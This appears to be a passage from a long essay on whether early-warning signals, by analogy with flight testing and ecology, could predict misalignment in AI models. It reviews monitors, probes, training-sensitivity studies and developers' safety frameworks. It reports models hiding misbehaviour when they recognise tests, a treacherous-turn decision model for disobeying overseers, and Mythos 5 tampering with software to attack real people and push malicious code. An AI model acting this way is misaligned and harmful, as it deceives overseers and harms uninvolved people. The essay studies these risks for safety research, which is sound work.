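In an earlier abstract, Costa and Vicente called the two metrics a "sensitive diagnostic". They measured the metrics only before and after fine-tuning, so their data cannot show whether character play becomes erratic before misaligned answers appear. Measuring both in successive saved versions of a model would show which comes first. The increased spread also cannot show how quickly a model recovers from a disturbance, because one rating does not influence the next.

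Rao and colleagues also tracked a simpler signal, the size of the weight updates that training called for. Neither this nor the turn in the adapter's path reliably coincided with changes in behaviour.

A late alarm does less harm in training than in flight, because developers can go back to an earlier saved version. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the runs that became misaligned, going back to the last safe version would lose little skill on the coding task. But developers would first have to notice the misalignment, and if their test missed it, they would keep the wrong version.

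### Changes during a conversation

Timing matters more in conversation because developers cannot withdraw what a model has already told a user. In an exploratory study of 26 long dialogues, a researcher instructed Llama-3.1-70B never to use contractions in 14 of them and tried to talk it into unsafe answers in the other 12. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues. In 20 of these, the break was abrupt, most often around turn 10, and the researcher found no rise in variance beforehand.

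This is a weak test of critical slowing down, because the researcher recorded activations only at every fifth turn from 5 to 30. For a failure at turn 10, there is one earlier recording, or two if the model failed just after the recording at turn 10. One or two recordings can't establish a trend in variance or autocorrelation, and slowing that lasted three or four turns could fall between recordings. Some of the abruptness may come from the task, because a single contraction breaks the rule even if the tendency to use one has grown gradually.

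At turn 5, activations in the last layers predicted eventual failure with 71.4% accuracy. Since all 12 dialogues about unsafe answers failed, nine of the other 14 must have failed too. If the accuracy refers to those 14, ten predictions were correct, only one more than if failure had been predicted every time.

A larger effort uses survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) treats a model's first inconsistent answer as the event and fits a Weibull model, in which the probability of getting past turn t is

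S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^k)

Here τ sets the time scale, and k determines whether the risk rises or falls as the conversation goes on. Features of the conversation lengthen or shorten τ. A conversation that has reached turn t will fail within the next h turns with probability 1 − S(t + h)/S(t). For example, with k = 2 and τ = 8, a conversation that has reached turn 4 has a 27% chance of failing in the next two turns. If τ is 4 instead, the chance is 71%.

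In the fitted model, abrupt shifts in meaning greatly increased the risk of an inconsistent answer, while gradual changes of topic were associated with greater resilience. Alarms based on the fitted model came several turns before the first inconsistent answer in most failing conversations, with a modest number of false alerts. They give advance warning, but they rely on the size of the disturbances rather than on how well the AI system recovers from them, much as if a flight-test team monitored gusts but not damping.

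*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to modelling recovery. Its equations describe how a language model's activations change from sentence to sentence, switching between several regimes that each have their own linear dynamics. The researchers fitted the equations to about 3,000 chains of reasoning, each about 50 sentences long, in which misleading prompts were meant to change what Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B treated as true. The switching model predicted these shifts better than a model with a single regime or a standard neural network. In principle, the eigenvalues of each regime's linear dynamics could give its recovery rate, but better prediction of the shifts does not by itself show that recovery slowed before them.

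### Warnings within a single response

A language model sometimes gets stuck in a loop and repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, use these loops to demonstrate PREWARN, a protocol for testing whether a monitor raises an alarm before a failure begins. The monitor gives each token a score as the model writes, and raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold. The protocol requires a set of responses in which someone has marked the onset, the token at which each failure starts. It has three steps:

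1. Choose an acceptable error rate and use one set of responses to find a threshold that meets it. For loops, the main tests allowed an alarm in at most 5% of healthy responses.
2. Keep the threshold fixed and run the monitor on new responses.
3. Compare the first alarm in each failing response with the onset. An alarm before the onset counts as a warning, and a later one only as detection.

Most earlier studies evaluated monitors by accuracy or AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing response scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. De Negri and colleagues calculate AUROC using only the highest token score in each response. That token usually lies deep inside the loop, so a monitor can get a perfect AUROC even if it reacts a thousand tokens late.

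One rule in the comparison raises an alarm only when a response reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens. Every loop runs to that limit, so the rule has an AUROC above 0.998 for all three models tested, even though its median alarm comes about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop begins. Accuracy is equally misleading, because only 3.2% of one model's test responses looped, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 96.8% of the time.

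A widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis also did worse when only its early predictions were counted. In an evaluation cited by De Negri and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 over those made before clinicians had begun to respond, which is slightly worse than guessing.

To look for real warnings, De Negri and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models, had another model mark the loops, and checked the test labels by hand. They trained the probes to respond from 256 tokens before each loop began. The table shows results for probes that read the unmodified models. The untrained rules use recent repetition, the model's confidence or response length, and the random alarms show the performance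 expected by chance.

| Model | First alarm before the loop: probe | Best untrained rule | Random alarms | Median first alarm from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 30% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 36% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 20% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

De Negri and colleagues also trained probes together with adapters in the layers below them. On Apertus, the best of these gave a median warning of 232 tokens before the loop began. On Mistral, even the adapted probes usually raised their first alarm after the loop had begun. A warning of a couple of hundred tokens, a short passage of text, is enough for a program to stop or restart the response automatically, though De Negri and colleagues have not tried this.

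AUROC would have been a poor guide to choosing among the probes. On Apertus, it was above 0.96 for every layer probed, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of the last 256 tokens before a loop as the probe at the worst layer.

Roughly half of the Llama probe's alarms before any loop were true at the false-alarm rates in the test, with about 170 true warnings and about 180 false alarms in healthy responses. On Apertus, where loops are rarer, about 28% were true. These rates may still be acceptable because restarting a healthy response does little harm.

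Performance also fell on programming and medical prompts from sources that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training. The Llama and Mistral probes still detected almost every loop, but their first alarm came before the loop in only 20% of cases for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The performance of adapted probes fell less, and on Apertus they raised an alarm before almost all of the 24 loops in this set.

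The signal may partly reflect response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting that a response is long. The lead times are measured to the start of the first cycle, before any repetition is visible, and placing the onset later would make every warning look earlier.

None of the untrained rules warned much more often than random alarms did. The repetition rules respond to text that has already repeated, and the confidence rules respond when the model assigns high probability to one next token, which happens after the loop has started. None of these rules measures recovery from a disturbance, so their failure is not evidence against critical slowing down.

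### What trained classifiers have to learn from

De Negri and colleagues trained their probes, and Nghiem and colleagues their monitor, on failures that had already happened. To see how much this matters, Nghiem and colleagues removed some of the dangerous examples from their classifier's training data. The classifier missed 7.6% of dangerous versions when trained without the datasets of harmful medical, financial and professional advice, but 68% when trained without the dataset on extreme sports, the only other one that had made all four models misaligned.

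A classifier can also fail on a new model. When Nghiem and colleagues applied theirs to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it missed every dangerous version. Retraining it on that model's runs reduced the misses to 16%. The classifier also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and retraining did not make it reliable on them.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the directions representing properties such as factuality shift as a conversation develops. In the Gemma 3 family, the shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight model than in the largest one tested, and the 4-billion-weight model showed little change. A probe trained on short prompts could therefore become misleading in a long conversation, perhaps more so in larger models.

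O'Brien and colleagues applied a neural network trained on simulated tipping points to lakes, and it had a similar weakness. A generic signal would not require examples of failure, but someone would still have to show that it changes before the failure in question.

### Disturbing a model and measuring the response

The most direct generic test is to disturb a system and time its recovery. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) reports a simple version of this test with three reinforcement learning algorithms. While the algorithms were learning to control a simulated running robot, the researchers briefly raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 remained stable. All three had performed about equally well beforehand, so performance alone had not revealed the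 difference. But a single disturbance shows only whether a system survives it. Tracking the approach to a threshold would require repeated disturbances small enough for the system to recover from.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, disturbed a language model at ten points during its initial training. At each point they made two copies, changed one very slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. A model in training has no fixed resting state, so they measured whether the copies moved together or apart. The average growth rate of a small difference over K steps is

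(1/K) ln(final difference/initial difference)

If it is negative, the difference is dying away, and its size plays the part of a recovery rate.

In a model with 77 million weights, the effect of a small disturbance depended strongly on when in training it was made. Liu and colleagues trained copies of the model that differed by a nominal 10⁻⁵ disturbance to the weights. After 200 steps, the next weight update differed between the copies by 96% of its size if they had started from step 2,000, but by only 4% if they had started from step 4,000. At one sensitive point, the copies gave different most likely next tokens in 36% of cases after 200 steps, and fewer than 1% of the texts they generated were identical. Their losses were nearly the same, so someone monitoring only the loss would have missed the divergence.

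The system's state includes both the weights and the running averages of past updates that the training algorithm keeps. Disturbing the averages had about as much effect as disturbing the weights. A finished model released without the averages would not contain enough information to repeat the test.

Liu and colleagues found similar contrasts in two further runs of the small model and in a model with about 1.5 billion weights, though the most sensitive point came at a different step in each run. They did not measure dispositions or bring a model towards a known threshold. The small model's loss kept falling after its most sensitive point, so high sensitivity did not mean that training was about to fail. To find out whether high sensitivity precedes a change in disposition, researchers would have to repeat the measurement while gradually increasing the share of harmful data.

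They would also have to choose carefully what to measure. When Liu and colleagues trained the larger model with a different algorithm, the difference between the copies' weights shrank about sixfold while the difference between their predictions grew. Anyone who tracked only the weights would have concluded that the model was recovering.

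## Could such measurements warn about more capable systems?

Liu and colleagues were able to compare two nearly identical copies of a model in training. Climate scientists can't do this with the Atlantic, and that difference is the best reason to expect early warnings to work better for AI than they have for ocean currents.

A developer who saves a model's weights and its training algorithm's running averages can copy the whole system as often as the budget allows. The developer can then disturb every copy in the same way at the same moment, without having to wait for natural noise or guess its strength. If a copy goes wrong, the developer can return to an earlier saved version, change one thing and run it again to find the cause. Boulton and colleagues' simulated Atlantic collapse gave a warning only after about 550 years of monitoring, whereas a developer who needs more data can run more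 copies.

Developers can also look inside the system while it runs, and they can stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required for the activity it covers. The company can halt a model's output in its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

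Finally, developers can cross a threshold on purpose, as NASA did when it flew a wing to destruction. They can train a small, isolated model until it becomes misaligned. Afterwards they know where the threshold was and whether their measurements gave warning of it.

### A programme modelled on flight testing

Suppose a developer wants to know how many exploitable tasks reinforcement learning can include before a model becomes broadly misaligned. The control parameter is the share of tasks on which the model can cheat. A test programme could work like this:

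1. Train at one share until the model's behaviour settles.
2. Make many copies and give each the same disturbance, such as 20 training steps that reward cheating.
3. Resume the original training and measure how quickly a chosen property, such as movement along a harmful direction in the activations, returns to its earlier value.
4. Before raising the share, write down the recovery rate expected at the next setting.
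5. Stop if the measured rate falls outside the predicted range, or if the next setting would come too close to the estimated threshold.

Suppose the recovery rate is 1.00 per hundred steps when 10% of tasks are exploitable, and 0.80 when 20% are. A straight line through these rates reaches zero at 60%. If the model is approaching a fold, the squares of the rates should fall in a straight line instead, which puts the threshold at about 38%. At 30%, the first assumption predicts a rate of 0.60 and the second predicts 0.53, so measuring the rate there next can help to choose between them.

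If the measured rate is 0.54, the fold looks more likely and the threshold stays at about 38%. With the 15% margin that regulators use for airliners, the developer would go no higher than 33%. Another step of ten percentage points would pass the threshold.

Separating the two predictions requires many copies. If the recovery rate estimated from one copy has a standard error of 0.2, averaging 400 copies at each setting reduces the error to 0.01. The predictions then differ by nearly three standard errors, after accounting for the errors at the earlier settings. With 46 copies, the number of yeast populations that Dai and colleagues used, they differ by only about one standard error. Running hundreds of copies is feasible for a small model but probably not for the largest ones.

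The 15% margin also comes from aircraft, and nobody has comparable experience with dispositions, so a developer would have to set the first margin by judgement and make it generous.

### What developers' frameworks require

Developers' safety frameworks already include alert thresholds and buffers, but mainly for capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A system's dispositions can change while its capabilities stay the same.

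Anthropic sets its test interval largely by the calendar. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The October 2024 version was closer to a flight test in one respect, because it included a test interval that didn't depend on time. It called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, though fourfold is a large step.

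Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the idea of lead time. Under version 3.1, published in April, the company tests each new frontier model before its first external release and retests later versions if their capabilities have risen meaningfully. Its "early warning evaluations" estimate how close a model is to a critical capability level. Google sets alert thresholds below that level so that an alert should come before a model reaches it, even if the model would do so between two full assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds to preserve what it calls a safety buffer, but it doesn't give the buffer's size. After an alert, it can reset the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant.

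Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the model tested and a dangerous capability. According to a review from October 2024 on the company's policy page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic dropped the number, explaining that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

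Anthropic's rules for stopping have changed too and, unlike a flight-test crew's limit, now depend partly on what competitors are doing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The current policy commits it to delay highly capable models only in certain situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases Anthropic may still pause, but has not promised to.

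OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two main levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, safeguards must also cover development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had rated earlier models High. Within a month, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The first announcement came before release, so it was an early warning for deployment, but for development it may only have been detection, since Astra could already have crossed the threshold.

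OpenAI's next steps are the closest real case to stepwise testing. After the first results on Astra and a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI said in August that it also held back its largest planned run while it tested behaviour and safeguards on smaller ones. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) that someone from another team must write a dissenting assessment, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. Such documentation would be a natural place to include a predicted recovery rate and a stopping margin.

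These policies do cover dispositions to some extent. Anthropic's risk reports cover its models' "propensities", and OpenAI (2026) includes loss of control in a separate governance framework that it published in May. But none of the three companies' frameworks requires anyone to disturb a model and measure how long it takes to recover, or to predict the result before training continues.

### Changing behaviour without losing stability

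A capable system might behave well only as long as it judges that misbehaving would fail. Writers on AI risk call the switch to misbehaving a treacherous turn. The possibility is a serious objection to the whole programme of looking for early-warning signals, because the system need not become unstable before it switches.

Suppose a system values obeying at 1, disobeying successfully at 10 and disobeying unsuccessfully at −10. If it estimates its chance of success as p, disobeying is worth

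10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This exceeds 1 when p is above 0.55. At p = 0.5 the system obeys just as reliably as at p = 0.1, and a developer who disturbed its training would see it recover just as fast. Only the system's estimate of the circumstances changes, not its decision rule, and one more piece of information may be enough to make it stop obeying.

One reply is that the gap between the value of obeying and the value of disobeying shrinks gradually, even if behaviour does not change gradually. Disobeying is worth 9 less than obeying at p = 0.1 and 1 less at p = 0.5. If researchers could read this gap from the model's activations, they could use it like the flutter margin, which declines while damping still looks adequate. They would first need to know that the system compares these values and where it does so, which they could not learn from a recovery rate.

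Developers could also search for the rule before the circumstances arise, by staging situations in which disobedience looks increasingly likely to succeed and noting where the model's behaviour changes. Dai and colleagues mapped a threshold in a similar way by starting yeast cultures at many densities. A language model, however, may detect that a situation is staged.

Current systems may not follow such a simple rule. During a UK government cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack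 would harm real people. Knowing what the model believed about its situation would therefore not have been enough to predict its actions.

### When the model recognises the test

OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices a test may behave better than it would with real users.

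Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, but even a partial effect could badly distort a measurement. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, a 30% rate of harmful behaviour in the rest will appear as 3% across all tests. Trends are no more reliable than single measurements, because the measured rate can fall while the true rate rises if models get better at recognising tests.

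The flight-test approach mainly measures how a model recovers from a change in its weights or training data. Because the training algorithm drives the recovery, a model would find it harder to fake than a good answer to a question. It might still manage to do so in reinforcement learning, where its own choices determine which behaviour training can reward. Researchers also have to run some text through the model to read its activations, which may differ when the model suspects a test.

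Developers can also collect evidence outside tests by monitoring training and employees' everyday use of a model, as OpenAI does. Such monitoring is also becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected.

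Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of alignment, but bad behaviour is still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

### Whether successive models lie on one curve

Engineers plot damping against airspeed for one aircraft. Plotting a disposition across successive AI models is like comparing different aircraft, because developers change the data, the rewards and often the design each time. Suppose one model breaks its rules in 40% of test scenarios and its successor in 4%. Nobody could have extrapolated the 4% rate from earlier models, and it would give no reason to expect an even lower rate in the next model.

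Even when newer models behave better, the cause can be disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October about whether models newer than Mythos 5 had behaved better because of improved training or because of awareness of being evaluated.

Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged rival companies to adopt perplexity as a common measure of capability. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if ten tokens were equally likely. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive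 capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

Developers could use perplexity to decide when to test a model, but it would be a poor control parameter for the model's dispositions. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on secure code did not, even though both copies started with the same perplexity.

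The better reply to the objection is to stop relying on a single curve across different models. Aircraft makers test each new type for flutter, reusing the procedure and their knowledge of what to measure, rather than extrapolating the flutter speed from an earlier type. A developer could likewise vary one parameter within one training recipe, where a curve is meaningful. This cannot provide a warning before the next model exists. Tests on smaller versions might do so if their thresholds changed predictably with size, but Liu and colleagues found that the most sensitive point in training differed even between runs of the same small model.

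### Calibrating without past crossings

Flutter engineers can check their methods against aircraft that fluttered, and ecologists can check theirs against lakes that changed state. There is no known case of a highly capable AI system crossing a stability threshold in its dispositions, so nobody can calculate how often a warning would have come in time. The base rate of such crossings is also unknown, and without it even a well-tested alarm would not give the probability of a crossing.

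Researchers can get some of the missing evidence by deliberately pushing small models across the threshold of instability. If a method gives timely warning in all of 20 such crossings, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a method that misses 14% of crossings has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 crossings without a miss, a number researchers could run on small models.

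These figures hold only for crossings like the ones in the experiments. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed every dangerous version when they moved it to a larger model without retraining. A generic signal might transfer better, and researchers could test this by calibrating on one size of model and predicting thresholds in the next. Repeated success over a wide range of sizes would be evidence that the signal transfers, but it would not cover kinds of failure that appear only in models larger than those tested.

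### Whether warnings would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will cause human extinction. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that people will not know how to interpret warning signs or what to do about them, though they do not deny that such signs will appear.

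Their example is the *Titan* submersible. The tourism company OceanGate fitted its carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and told critics that these would reveal any weakening. In 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough because a hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. The next few deep dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing all five people aboard.

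OceanGate's sensors had worked, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the company lacked the mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls it needed to recognise which readings were dangerous. They think AI researchers are in a worse position, with no theory of how a system's drives will shift as it becomes smarter or gains new options. Researchers can already induce AI systems to try to kill their operators in controlled experiments, but cannot tell how much of this is role-play, so an optimist can always dismiss it. Engineers in other fields learned to read such signs through repeated disasters, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive the first disaster with superintelligence to learn from it.

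A stopping rule fixed in advance addresses part of this. OceanGate did not need a complete theory to decide beforehand that it would stop diving after any permanent change in strain until someone had inspected the hull. Pace's team followed such a rule when it stopped adding nutrients to Peter Lake. But somebody has to choose the limit, and without a theory they will face pressure to relax it whenever an alarm seems to be false.

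The other reply is that an unreliable warning can still improve decisions. Suppose the next step in training has a 5% chance of crossing a harmful threshold. A signal detects 60% of crossings and gives a false alarm for 20% of safe steps, so it triggers a pause 22% of the time and misses a crossing 2% of the time. If a pause always prevents the harm, the average losses are as follows, counting each pause as a loss of 1.

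| Cost of a crossing | Ignore the signal | Pause when the signal appears | Always pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 1 |

If a crossing is 20 times as bad as a pause, following this mediocre signal is the best policy. If it is 1,000 times as bad, following the signal is still better than always continuing, but not better than stopping altogether. Over 20 such steps, the chance of at least one unprevented crossing rises to 33% for a developer who follows the signal and 64% for one who ignores it. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard both figures as intolerable, but someone who expects developers to continue whatever happens would see the drop from 64% to 33% as a large gain.

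The hopeful case assumes that developers will meet survivable versions of a failure first, and that these will resemble the dangerous version closely enough for developers to learn what to measure. OpenAI relies on a similar assumption in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it says it learns from "iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on the opposite assumption, that the first crossing that matters will be irreversible and that nobody will have learned from weaker systems how to foresee it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that many current trends in AI behaviour would reverse, perhaps suddenly, with sufficient capabilities. This is one reason to doubt the hopeful assumption, because measurements on today's models could then point the wrong way.
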